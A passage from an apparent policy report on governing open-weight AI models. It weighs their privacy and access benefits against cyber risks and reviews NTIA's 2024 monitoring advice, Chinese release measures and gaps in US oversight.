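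The supply of capable open models could also shrink. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the attack abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest Qwen without the weights. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan to release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive inside China. These measures would not take back models people have already downloaded.

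### The case for openness

Privacy from the developer is one of the main reasons to use an open model. A law firm can keep its clients' papers on its own servers without negotiating zero data retention, and no developer can change the terms or withdraw the model the firm depends on. Open weights also let universities and small companies build on models they could never afford to train. Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. Huang had a commercial interest in the spread of open models, because he then ran Nvidia, which sells the chips they run on.

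In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, weighed these benefits against the risks. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor them in three steps:

1. Collect evidence about what open and closed models can do and how people use them.
2. Compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk.
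3. Act if the risks of open release clearly outweigh the benefits, for example by restricting access to certain models.

NTIA gave particular attention to the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. A restriction works best before anyone publishes the weights of a model with that ability, so a short runway leaves officials little time to act. The five months between Mythos Preview and the finding on Zhipu's model is less time than Congress usually needs to pass a law.

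NTIA also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Two years later, the government had neither restricted open weights nor built much of that capacity. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights, and the 2026 federal safety reviews apparently exclude them too, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Government testers did identify Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. That finding is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show who is using it.

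NTIA's advice was reasonable given the evidence available in 2024, but it depended on monitoring that the government mostly didn't do. The government could start by testing each major open model before release if the developer agrees, or immediately after release if it doesn't. It could also collect yearly figures from the cloud companies that serve these models and technical evidence from the victims of attacks. None of this would require developers to keep their weights private.
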